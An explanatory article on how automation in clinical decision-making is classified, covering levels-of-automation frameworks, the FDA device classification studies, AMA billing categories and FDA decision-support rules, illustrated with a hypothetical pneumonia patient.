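# Automation Roles in Clinical Decision-Making: What Machines Take Over from Clinicians

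## The four functions a machine can take over

Automation means that a machine performs a function that a person would otherwise perform. In clinical decision-making, that person is a clinician, such as a doctor or nurse, and the function is some part of the work that runs from noticing a patient's symptoms to treating their cause. Machines have done parts of this work for decades. Laboratory analysers, for example, count blood cells that technicians used to count under a microscope. Newer software reads scans, suggests diagnoses and adjusts insulin doses. Comparing such systems, or arguing about how far one should go, requires saying which part of a decision the machine has taken over and how much of that part it performs alone. Engineers and psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for this between 1951 and 2000, for uses including air traffic control and undersea robots.

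### One patient, four functions

A woman of 70 arrives at an emergency department with a fever, a cough and very fast breathing. The doctor senses, or collects facts, by asking how long she has been ill, listening to her chest, and ordering a blood test and a chest X-ray. The doctor then interprets those facts, judging how ill she is and whether the pale patch on the X-ray at the base of her right lung is fresh inflammation or an old scar. Doctors often judge severity with CURB-65, a score that gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. She has two points. The doctor decides that she has pneumonia, needs a certain antibiotic and should stay the night. Finally, the doctor and a nurse act on the decision. The doctor writes the prescription and the nurse sets up the drip.

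A machine can take over any of these stages. Information gathering, called "information acquisition" in the engineering literature, means collecting, sorting or sharpening data without interpreting them. Software does this when it fetches the woman's earlier X-rays from the archive or removes the graininess from today's. Information analysis produces something new from the raw data, such as the size of the patch or the probability that it is pneumonia, but does not answer the clinical question. Decision selection answers it, for example by concluding that she has pneumonia, should be admitted and should receive a particular drug at a particular dose. Action carries out the decision, for instance by sending the prescription to the pharmacy.

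Whether a result counts as analysis or a decision depends on the question. "Pneumonia" is the decision if the doctor wants a diagnosis, but only one of several considerations if the doctor wants to know whether the woman can go home. Similarly, a CURB-65 score of two is analysis, but if a hospital adds the rule "admit everyone with two points or more", the score also determines whether she is admitted.

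### Who does what better

Once the work is divided, an obvious way to assign each part is to give it to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) tried this for American air traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, were planning research for a control system that nobody had yet built. They judged that people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store built up over a long time, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at reacting fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing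 it, performing calculation and other deduction, and doing many things at once. These eleven statements are the Fitts list.

Under the Fitts list, a machine would watch the oxygen level of the woman with the cough through the night and add up her score. The doctor would read the film and remember the patient last winter whose "pneumonia" turned out to be a blood clot. Part of that division is already out of date, since software now reads chest films. Fitts and colleagues had warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Fitts later thought little of the exercise, and critics have objected that functions cannot simply be swapped between people and machines, but engineers went on citing the list. Sixty years after its publication, de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, attributed its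 survival partly to its simplicity and partly to how well it describes what designers actually automate.

The list has no entry for a function that a person and a machine share. But elsewhere in the same report, the psychologists outlined four degrees of human involvement, ranging from a control system with no human operators to one in which operators made most of the critical decisions with the help of better displays and computers.

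### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, turned degrees of sharing into a scale. Their subject was the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and in particular the case where a human operator supervises a computer that does some of the work by itself. At level 1 the computer gives no help. From there its share grows, and the steps are easiest to see if the task is to choose the woman's antibiotic:

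- At levels 2 and 3 the computer lists all the options, or narrows them to a few.
- At level 4 it recommends one drug.
- At level 5 it prescribes that drug if the doctor approves.
- At level 6 it prescribes the drug unless the doctor vetoes this within a set time.
- At level 7 it prescribes the drug and then informs the doctor.
- At levels 8 and 9 it informs the doctor only on request, or only when its own program calls for it.
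- At level 10 it decides and acts without reference to the doctor.

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most in a hospital, because it reverses what happens when nobody responds. If the doctor has to run to a cardiac arrest, the woman goes without her antibiotic at level 5 but receives it at level 6. Level 5 is therefore the highest level that requires prior approval, meaning a clinician must accept the machine's output before it affects the patient.

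The scale has a single dimension, which covers choosing an action and carrying it out. Software could measure the patch on the film, compare it with last year's and calculate a probability of pneumonia, but if it suggested no treatment, it would rank at level 1, the same level as a hospital with no computer. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

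### A level for each function

In the same year, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to each of the four functions. Gathering, analysis, decision and action can each range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees. The model therefore describes a system by four levels, where the older scale used only one.

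It is clear what a high level of automation means for a decision, but less clear for the earlier functions, gathering and analysis. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024), written by engineers at Airbus, defines six levels for each function, from 0 (no support) to 5 (fully automated). For gathering and analysis, the upper levels depend on who controls the machine's criteria. At level 2, the software filters and highlights data according to the user's settings. At level 4, the user can see the criteria but not change them, and at level 5 the user cannot see them either. A doctor who works with a level 5 summary of a patient's record therefore cannot tell what rule the software used to leave out the rest of the record.

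Their worked example is the arrival manager, a tool that uses flight plans, radar and weather data to calculate, largely by itself, the order in which aircraft should land. It may then propose an adjustment, such as delaying one flight by two minutes, which the controller has to approve. Only the controller gives instructions to the crew. The tool therefore scores high on gathering and analysis, low on decision and zero on action. In heavier traffic, its designers could raise the last two without changing the others. Ruscio and colleagues argue that one-dimensional scales cannot classify such uneven systems unambiguously.

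Two invented pneumonia systems, the Reader and the Prescriber, show how much a single number can leave out. The levels in the table follow the Airbus scheme and reflect only what each product adds to the doctor's work.

| Function | The Reader | The Prescriber |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 4: collects results and old films, filters them by fixed criteria that the doctor can see | 0: the doctor questions and examines the patient and collects the results |
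| Information analysis | 4: measures the patch and computes a probability of pneumonia, again by fixed, visible criteria | 0: the doctor interprets the film and the blood test |
| Decision selection | 0: the doctor makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment | 4: selects an antibiotic from the findings that the doctor types in, and informs the doctor |
| Action | 0: the doctor writes the prescription | 4: sends the prescription, which the doctor can interrupt |
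| Average | 2 | 2 |

In the Airbus scheme, level 2 stands for a complex function under the operator's control. That is a fair summary of neither product, and for the Prescriber it is dangerously wrong, because the Prescriber sends drugs to patients without waiting for anyone. (The average is dubious arithmetic in any case. The levels are ranks, and nothing guarantees that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.)

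The two products also fail differently. Suppose the patch on the woman's film is an old scar. The Reader may classify it as inflammation and report a high probability of pneumonia, but a doctor who has last year's film can still disagree, and the woman gets no drug until the doctor orders it. With the Prescriber, the doctor would have to make the mistake. If the doctor types "inflammation", the software selects an antibiotic that would be correct if the woman had pneumonia, and sends the prescription.

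Some evidence from law suggests that people care which function a machine takes over. In *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) applied the four functions to the work of judges and asked 296 people in Lithuania what degree of automation would give the fairest outcome at each stage. Respondents favoured an intermediate level for gathering information and a lower level for the other three functions. The survey recorded beliefs about fairness in courts in one country, so it does not show what works in a clinic. But it suggests that a question like "should a computer help to decide?" is too broad, because the same person can hold different views about different functions.

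### Choosing an allocation

A profile describes a system but does not evaluate it. Parasuraman and colleagues give designers two sets of criteria for judging an allocation, meaning a particular division of work between person and machine. In their view, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and it can create new coordination work. The primary criteria therefore concern its effects on the people who remain in the system, specifically their workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill.

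Software buyers tend to have workload in mind, and automation can either reduce or increase it. The Reader spares the doctor a search through old records. The Prescriber spares the doctor a choice and some typing, but someone has to monitor the prescriptions it sends out. Ruscio and colleagues point out that a high level of automated action can create the new task of supervising it.

Awareness of the situation means knowing enough about what is going on to step in. Fitts and colleagues recognized in 1951 that a controller cannot take over in an emergency without an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and shortly before it. The doctor using the Prescriber has examined the woman and knows her condition well, but may be unsure which drug she is on. The doctor using the Reader knows exactly what treatment she is getting, but knows her history only as the software has filtered it.

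Complacency sets in when a machine is usually right and the person stops checking. The 1951 report described people as poor monitors, who grow bored and inattentive during long inactive stretches and sometimes fall asleep, and proposed that machines monitor people instead. In the pneumonia case, the doctor would prescribe and a program would block the order if the woman is allergic to penicillin. The report also anticipated the loss of skill, giving the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and gets worse at flying by hand. By the same reasoning, the Reader could weaken the doctor's skill at reading chest films, and the Prescriber could weaken the doctor's knowledge of antibiotics.

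Designers consider the secondary criteria only after the primary ones. They include the machine's reliability and how serious the consequences are when a decision or action is wrong. Reliability is secondary because, in any system that relies on a person to catch the machine's errors, the machine's accuracy alone does not determine how well the pair performs, and a very accurate machine gives the person little practice at catching errors. Functions that might otherwise deserve the same level can need different ones because their errors differ in seriousness. The doctor loses a minute if the Reader highlights the wrong old film, but a patient with a severe penicillin allergy may die if the Prescriber sends her penicillin. Designers could reasonably accept level 4 for the highlighting and refuse it for the prescribing, even if both were right equally often.

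The model is qualitative. It sets out what designers should examine and in what order, but it has no formula for weighing time saved against a gradual loss of skill.

### Decision support, autonomy and AI

Definitions of automation differ in how much of a function the machine must perform. *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines it as the "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human formerly carried out. Read strictly, this excludes a program that proposes an antibiotic and waits for approval, and much medical software works this way. The wider definition, which lets a machine perform all or part of a function, fits the idea of levels of automation better.

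In terms of the four functions, decision support is a form of automation rather than an alternative to it. Decision support is software that supplies information or advice while a clinician keeps the decision. It automates gathering or analysis to any degree, or decision selection up to the point where a clinician must still approve. A vendor who says that a product "only supports" the doctor therefore has not yet said how much of the doctor's work it does.

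Autonomy is the extent to which a machine performs a function without a clinician, and it makes sense only relative to that function. The Reader is highly autonomous in measuring the patch, because nobody repeats the measurement, but it has no autonomy in treatment. Autonomy is also relative to a function in classifications of actual medical devices.

"Artificial intelligence", or AI, refers to a family of techniques for building software, such as neural networks that learn from examples, and not to the role the software plays. Information analysis can be done by a doctor who adds up CURB-65 on paper, by a ten-line program that calculates it from the record, or by a neural network that was trained on thousands of past patients and estimates the same risk in a way nobody can follow. Conversely, the same technique can sharpen an X-ray, measure a patch, identify it as pneumonia or run an infusion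 pump. A large language model, which is an AI system trained on text that can converse, summarise and recommend, may only condense the woman's record, or it may order her antibiotic, depending on which hospital systems it has access to and whether the order needs a doctor's signature.

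## Sorting medical systems by function and by independence

Real devices are harder to classify than the Reader and the Prescriber, which were invented to illustrate a scheme. In 2021, David Lyell and co-workers at Macquarie University in Sydney published a classification of 49 devices that used machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared all 49 for use by clinicians by February 2020. The team labeled each device by the function it automates and by its independence, or autonomy, in performing that function.

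### Forty-nine devices, two labels

For the first label, Lyell's team went through the four functions in order and recorded the last one that a device automates. Software that measures a lump and then classifies it as suspicious therefore counts under decision selection, and the statistics do not show that it also measures.

| Function | Example | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | SubtleMR removes noise from MRI scans | 4 |
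| Information analysis | IcoBrain measures the volume of brain structures | 14 |
| Decision selection | ProFound AI marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast | 29 |
| Action | FluoroShield steers the X-ray beam during live imaging to reduce the radiation dose | 2 |

The other acting device, Caption Guidance, automatically captures a heart ultrasound once the picture is good enough. Neither acting device treats patients, so the bottom row sounds more ambitious than it was. The four gathering devices also had a modest role, since they cleaned up images that a scanner had already taken and collected no new information.

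The second label has three values. An assistive device does work that overlaps with that of the clinician, who must confirm or approve its output. A device that provides autonomous information produces a result, such as a measurement, that the clinician can use without redoing it, but the clinician still makes the decision. A device that makes autonomous decisions reaches the conclusion itself, and then either a clinician or the device acts on it. Twenty-three devices were assistive, 12 provided autonomous information and 14 made autonomous decisions.

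ProFound AI shows why function and independence need separate scales. When the software marks a spot on a mammogram, it judges that the spot may be cancer. Breast screening is meant to answer that question, so the software selects a decision. It is still assistive, because a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, reads the same images at the same time and confirms or dismisses the marks. IcoBrain performs an earlier function with more independence, since its label does not require anyone to check the measurement. A single scale would have to rank one of the two above the other, and either order would mislead. ProFound AI was not unusual. At least 15 of the 29 devices that selected a decision did so as assistants, since only 14 of all 49 devices decided autonomously.

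IDx-DR has the same function as ProFound AI but far more independence. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes in primary care practices, which refer patients to a specialist based on its result.

Two members of the team rated every device separately. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.97 for independence but only 0.70 for function (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). Independence was probably easier to agree on because the official description often states it. The description of EnsoSleep, for example, requires a qualified clinician to verify every event the software scores in a sleep recording. Function depends on the clinical question, which is often debatable. The team classified software that measures how much blood the heart pumps out as analysis, and software that grades breast density as decision selection, although both turn an image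 into a simple result. Presumably the grade counts as a decision because grading is itself the radiologist's task.

The near-perfect figure for independence is based on what manufacturers intended, not on how clinicians use the devices. Of the six devices that reported whether a patient had a disease, the raters classified all but IDx-DR as assistive. The official descriptions of assistive devices leave the final decision to the clinician or limit reliance on the output. Lyell's team suspected that this wording partly reflects law and liability. In practice, a radiologist who accepts every mark ProFound AI makes gives it more independence than its description does.

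### The device list since 2020

These counts are now out of date. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list of AI devices up to June 2026. The agency added 18 in 2016 and 335 in 2025. New versions of a product count separately, and merging them left 1,195 distinct devices, still more than twenty times the Sydney sample. About a quarter of the authorisations were for imaging machines, such as ultrasound and MRI scanners, with built-in AI that the user may not notice.

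The best comparison for independence is *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025), a follow-up from Macquarie University that covered 104 devices from May 2021 to April 2023. In the older sample, 47% of devices were assistive, 24% provided autonomous information and 29% made autonomous decisions. In the newer one, the shares were 52%, 27% and 21%. The drop in autonomous decisions involves only a few devices and could easily be due to chance, but the figures don't show devices becoming steadily more independent, at least up to 2023.

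Function is harder to follow over time, because later researchers sorted devices into different categories. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, divided the 1,357 entries on the FDA list in January 2026 into five groups:

- 57.5% interpreted images or signals.
- 28.0% gave decision support or predictions.
- 7.7% helped to plan or deliver treatment.
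- 5.7% took measurements or built models.
- 1.1% handled workflow, such as routing images to the right program.

Their two raters initially agreed on 96% of entries, which looks much better than the Sydney result for function, but they had detailed rules about where each type of product belongs. A single group can also include products with different functions. "Image and signal interpretation" includes software that reconstructs a scan (gathering), software that outlines organs (analysis) and software that finds tumours (decision selection). High agreement on these groups therefore does not show how many devices select decisions.

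*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classification of FDA devices in which 58% measured something or located a feature in an image, and only 29% performed triage, detection or diagnosis. These figures seem to contradict the Sydney study, in which 59% of devices selected a decision. Changes in the market may explain part of the gap, but different definitions probably explain part of it too. A program that locates a suspicious feature counts as selecting a decision under the Sydney rules, but may count only as locating a feature under the other classification.

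Freyer and colleagues had the same difficulty with 36 devices for intensive care. They placed 32 of them under "assessment", but noted that this label misses an important distinction between outputs that only add information and outputs that shape what happens next. A program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changes care only if the hospital has linked its alerts to a response, such as closer monitoring or early treatment. The rule "admit everyone with two points or more" linked the CURB-65 score to a response in the same way. The software is the same whether or not a hospital has such a rule, so a list of devices cannot record the difference.

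### Other ways to draw the lines

The two labels from Sydney describe devices that already exist. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, were more interested in what designers should build, and they distinguish three modes:

- **Autonomy:** the machine performs a task that needs no direct human input. Its output feeds into later work as information, or serves as a decision that people only monitor.
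- **Assistance:** the machine produces clues, diagnoses or recommendations, and a person reviews them and accepts or rejects them.
- **Augmentation:** the person does the task, because automating it is undesirable or infeasible, and the machine supports the person's reasoning.

For the woman with pneumonia, an assisting program would propose an antibiotic, while an augmenting program might list three, with the advantages and risks of each, and leave the choice open. Sokol and colleagues, who are wary of automating clinical judgement, want designers to choose the mode separately for each activity, from acquiring data to carrying out a decision. The Sydney labels have no equivalent of augmentation because they classify programs by who supplies the information and the answer, and a program can help a doctor think without supplying either.

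In 2020, Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak started instead from risk. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a short summary of their proposal, presents it as a guide for regulation and clinical evaluation. They borrowed the idea of levels from self-driving cars. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The first two are assistive and the other three are autonomous. A system's level depends on who watches for a medical event and responds to it, whether there is a backup decision-maker, and how narrow a range of patients and settings the system is for. At level 3, a clinician is the backup. A level 5 system would work alone in any medical setting. Bitterman and her co-authors thought this unlikely in the near term because developers would have to repeat the clinical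 evaluation for every new field and population. They also wanted developers to test a system as an assistant before evaluating it as an autonomous one.

Backup and range of use add information that the Sydney labels leave out. Those labels do not distinguish a retinal camera with an eye specialist on call from the same camera with no backup, or a program for adults at one hospital from a program for everyone. The drawback is that one number now combines several considerations.

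*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from L0 to L3 for large language models. At L0, a model gives general explanations, such as what an MRI is, but no personal advice. At L1, it restructures or combines records, for instance by extracting the medication list from a discharge note. At L2, it makes a recommendation about one patient, such as whether an MRI is appropriate, but it cannot operate other software or change the record. At L3, it can do both. For example, it might assemble earlier results, draft the order for the scan and queue it for a clinician to sign. Ye and colleagues see a practical reason for going beyond L2. At that level, clinicians have to turn the model's text into orders and messages by hand, which adds work and can cause copying errors.

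Ye and colleagues call these levels of autonomy, but they differ mainly in function. An L3 model still needs a clinician's approval before anything happens, so the scale stops at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's 10 and has no place for the Prescriber. The lowest level, L0, can have the least supervision, because when a patient types a general question into a chatbot, the answer usually arrives without any clinician having read it. L0 ranks lowest because the model does not tailor its answer to the patient.

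Some recent frameworks try to show the separate considerations behind each level. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* describes each level under several headings, including who holds decision authority, what oversight applies, where the system may operate and how risky it is. This is more informative than a number alone. But each level still requires a specific combination of these attributes, so a system with close oversight and a very wide range of uses may not fit any level.

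Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, go further for robots in clinical care. They define the boundaries of the task, then assess autonomy, safety, fit with the workflow and human factors as linked but distinct dimensions. Lyell's team used "autonomy" to mean how far a device works without clinicians, whereas Wu and colleagues use it to mean an ability of the whole team of people, AI and robots, working under human authority, which includes escalating uncertain cases. A robot that stops and calls a nurse whenever it is unsure might therefore rate high on autonomy by Wu and colleagues' definition and low by Lyell's.

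### One device under seven schemes

BriefCase is a program that checks scans as they arrive. If it detects signs of an urgent problem, such as bleeding in the brain, it notifies the radiologist, who can then read that scan sooner. Lyell's team and Rowe's team classified BriefCase themselves. The classifications in the other rows of the table come from applying each scheme's definitions to BriefCase.

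| Scheme | Where BriefCase belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell's team | Decision selection, autonomous decision | It decides which scans to flag, and nobody approves the flag |
| Rowe and colleagues | Clinical decision support and prediction | Its main output is a notification |
| Sokol and colleagues | Autonomy, for the flagging | Flagging needs no human input and feeds into the radiologist's work |
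| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Level 2, clinical decision support | The radiologist still reads the scan and responds |
| Ye and colleagues | Between L2 and L3 | It alerts staff by itself, which exceeds L2, but nobody signs off the alert, as L3 would require |
| Dentistry framework | L1, assistive | Alerts count as support if the software cannot commit an action |
| Wu and colleagues | No single label | Each dimension needs its own assessment |

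So the same program makes an "autonomous decision" in one row and is "assistive" in another. The rows differ mainly because they classify different tasks, not because anyone misread the product. BriefCase decides alone which scan deserves attention first, but the radiologist diagnoses the bleed, and the program only helps with timing. Lyell's team classified the device by the triage it was cleared for, while level 2 in Bitterman's scheme makes sense only if the task being classified is diagnosis.

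The choice of task also affects how risky the program looks. The dentistry framework rates the risk at L1 as very low, which may be fair for software that highlights tooth decay while the dentist is looking at the same film. A false alarm from a triage program can push other patients down the queue, and a missed bleed can wait longer than it should. Those patients bear a cost even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan. (Ye's scheme is a poor fit for a different reason, which is that its authors wrote it for language models and BriefCase reads images.)

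Billing codes and legal risk classes also sort medical systems, but for other purposes. The two labels from Sydney are the most useful of the seven for describing what BriefCase does, provided that whoever applies them also states the task. For example, "selects which scans to flag, without approval" makes clear what the system does, which "autonomous" or "level 2" alone does not.

### The dispute over levels

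Some critics think better labels will not fix the idea of levels. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued in 2020 that the traditional scales assume a person must lose whatever control the machine gains. He proposed separate axes for human control and computer automation, and urged designers to aim high on both. In one of his examples, pain relief, a simple morphine drip involves little automation and gives the patient little control. With a patient-controlled pump, the patient presses a button for a dose, and the pump blocks any dose that would come too soon. If the hospital adds sensors and software that alert staff to trouble, automation increases and the patient can still request doses.

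The example also shows that a single number can't record who controls what. The patient, the nurse and the manufacturer each control something about that pump. *When Doctors and AI Interact* raises a related objection to the levels borrowed from cars. Many people have contributed, directly or indirectly, to the instructions an algorithm follows, so its "autonomy" is hard to define, yet a scale can tempt readers to conclude that responsibility passes from the doctor to the designer as automation increases. This is a good reason not to use a scale to assign blame, but a weaker reason to stop describing independence, because a hospital still has to know whether a clinician will see a system's results before they affect anyone.

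Defenders of levels of automation can accept much of Shneiderman's argument, because the 2000 model already allows a system to automate one function heavily and leave another to people. In the improved pain pump, for example, software monitors for problems and the patient requests the dose. Within a single function, the trade-off between automation and human control is harder to avoid. If the Prescriber chooses the antibiotic and sends the order without asking, the doctor has not chosen it, however good the screen is.

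Clinicians may also lose control when a seemingly harmless function is automated. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a qualitative study of intensive care, proposes a separate level of automation for each task. It predicts that partial automation of diagnosis and prescribing will preserve physicians' freedom to decide, but that the higher level proposed for data analysis could threaten it. This is a forecast, not a measurement, but it suggests that Shneiderman's combination of high automation and high control requires deliberate design.

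Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how operators run nuclear power plants, went further. In 2018 they suggested, on practical grounds, that the field might do better to abandon levels of automation as a guide to design. Research on levels predicts that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Much of the evidence for this trade-off came from simplified laboratory tasks. When they looked for it among licensed operators in a realistic control-room simulator, they did not find it.

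Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the 2000 model, replied with colleagues that the simulator study had not properly tested the prediction. A 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and others also supports their side, since it pooled 18 experiments and found the trade-off. Neither side studied doctors. An intensive care unit is more like a control room than a laboratory game, which is a reason to take Jamieson and Skraaning seriously, but one negative result from nuclear operators cannot show that the trade-off doesn't affect clinicians.

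In the pooled experiments, the harm from a failure grew most sharply when automation went from analysing information to selecting a decision. If the same holds in medicine, this is the most important distinction for a hospital to make before it buys a device. It is probably also the distinction that Lyell's raters found hardest to make, since 43 of their 49 devices fell into one of these two categories.

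## The categories used in billing and regulation

The category a billing panel or regulator assigns to software can affect what a doctor may charge for, whether anyone checks the software before hospitals use it, and how closely a clinician has to supervise it. A researcher's label, such as "assistive", has none of these effects. Some official categories share their names with research categories but mean something else.

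The rules are easier to compare when applied to a single example, an invented program called the Adviser. It reads the record of the woman with pneumonia, calculates her risk of getting worse, recommends one antibiotic, and waits for the doctor to accept or reject the recommendation.

### What "assistive" means on a bill

American doctors bill insurers with codes from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list of medical services that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. Companies that want a code for an AI service consult AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the panel in charge of the codes revised in May 2026. It sorts software by its output and by the role of that output in care:

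- **Assistive** software supplies relevant data without deriving a score, index or category, and it draws no conclusions. A doctor has to interpret the output and write the report.
- **Augmentative** software derives a number or category that differs in kind from the data that went in, such as a risk score. It does not draw a conclusion from the result.
- **Autonomous** software derives such results without a doctor's involvement at the time, and also interprets them. It gives a definitive diagnosis or recommends a specific treatment, and it may start the treatment.

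The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, the software makes a recommendation, which a doctor has to implement or reject. At Level II, the software can act without approval, but a doctor must first have a reasonable opportunity to stop it, for example after an alert. At Level III, the software starts treatment and continues unless a doctor intervenes. The doctor's job is then to check, usually over many such actions, whether the treatment is meeting its goals. These levels correspond roughly to levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so only Level I requires prior approval.

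Under the AMA's categories, the Adviser is therefore autonomous, at Level I, although Lyell's team and Sokol and colleagues would both class it as assistive. The AMA uses "assistive" only for software whose output is well short of an answer. "Augmentative" is just as confusing, because the AMA's augmentative software has to calculate something new, while Sokol and colleagues don't require this for augmentation. A hospital manager who sees "autonomous" in a billing code can't conclude that the software acts without a doctor.

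The panel revised the text partly because applicants and reviewers had trouble telling assistive from augmentative software, according to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The new wording helps, but it seems to leave a gap, because augmentative output must go beyond adding, averaging or measuring. IcoBrain's measurement of brain volume is not assistive because it is a number, but it may not be augmentative either because it is only a measurement. CURB-65 is also hard to classify. It is an established clinical scale, which suggests that it is augmentative, but it is also a simple sum. The panel can settle such cases when it reviews each application.

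The category matters for payment because it affects which work belongs to the doctor. The previous version, AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), required a doctor's interpretation and report for both assistive and augmentative services. The current version keeps that requirement for assistive software. For augmentative software, existing codes typically cover the doctor's work, such as considering a risk score during an ordinary consultation. A company also has to show that an augmentative output matches a measure already in clinical use or, if the output is new, that it affects how doctors manage patients.

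A code does not guarantee payment, because insurers decide what to cover. The panel has accepted 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, up from one in 2021, but most AI services receive temporary codes. These let the profession collect data on use and outcomes before a service meets the stricter evidence standard for a permanent code.

### Decision support that escapes device review

Billing categories do not determine whether the FDA regulates a program. That depends on whether the program is a medical device, and in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance is final but not legally binding. In simplified form, the criteria are:

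1. The software does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives the professional recommendations, without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

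The exclusion does not cover all decision-support software. The Reader analyses an X-ray, so it is a device even if it explains its output perfectly. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor counts as a pattern, and software that analyses it is a device. Software that advises patients is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

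The independent review criterion most directly concerns the division of work between doctor and machine. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show what is known about the individual patient and what is missing. The software can use machine learning, as long as the doctor gets enough information to judge the recommendation.

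In the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes if it names the guidelines it uses, shows how the patient meets their criteria, and flags missing data. A program that ranks depression treatments using published studies fails if the doctor cannot get the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. Even so, Sumant Ranji, who directs CODEX, a center for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, judged in the center's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the new guidance requires less transparency than before.

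The FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device because it assumes that nobody can properly review a recommendation in a hurry. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. An alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's record therefore needs FDA oversight, while a list of tests and treatments for adults with pneumonia symptoms may not. Pneumonia can lead to sepsis, so the same patient could need both programs within an hour. The law firm Covington & Burling points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

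The Adviser also recommends a single drug. The FDA regards a specific treatment output as directing the doctor's judgement, so the program fails the third criterion. But under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example in the guidance is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. So the Adviser could be "autonomous" for billing and still reach hospitals without FDA review.

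That leniency has limits. The program is still legally a device, so the FDA could start enforcing the requirements without asking Congress. Doctors may also disagree about whether only one antibiotic is appropriate, since they can often treat pneumonia with any of several drugs.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

The decision-support criteria mainly separate software that is a device from software that is not. The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests a graded approach for generative AI, which produces new text, images or audio.

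The horizontal axis of the grid shows what the software does. At the low end, it gives non-directive information, such as a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke. The next level is action-directing information, such as advice to go to an emergency department. Further along, the software acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the far end it acts fully autonomously. The vertical axis shows the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

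*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes where the agency's examples fall. The table adds a possible harm for each example.

| Example | What the software does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs an action | Limited: a rash may itch for longer |
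| Whether to go to hospital with chest pain | Directs an action | Severe: a heart attack may go untreated |
| Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Less severe than for stroke: the patient may take an unsuitable drug |
| Thrombolysis, or clot-dissolving treatment, for stroke | Acts autonomously | Severe: the drug can cause fatal bleeding |

The chest pain example shows why the grid needs both axes. The software only gives advice, but a patient who wrongly stays at home may die. Risk rises with both autonomy and consequence, so autonomous stroke treatment is clearly riskier than advice about poison ivy. It is harder to compare chest pain advice with autonomous prescribing for strep throat, because an error in the advice could do more harm but the prescribing involves more autonomy.

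Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, compares the axes to the two parts of risk analysis, the probability of harm and its severity. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) reasons that oversight decreases as autonomy increases, which makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm. That is sensible if all else is equal, but the probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. An autonomous program that rarely errs may be safer than a supervised one that often does.

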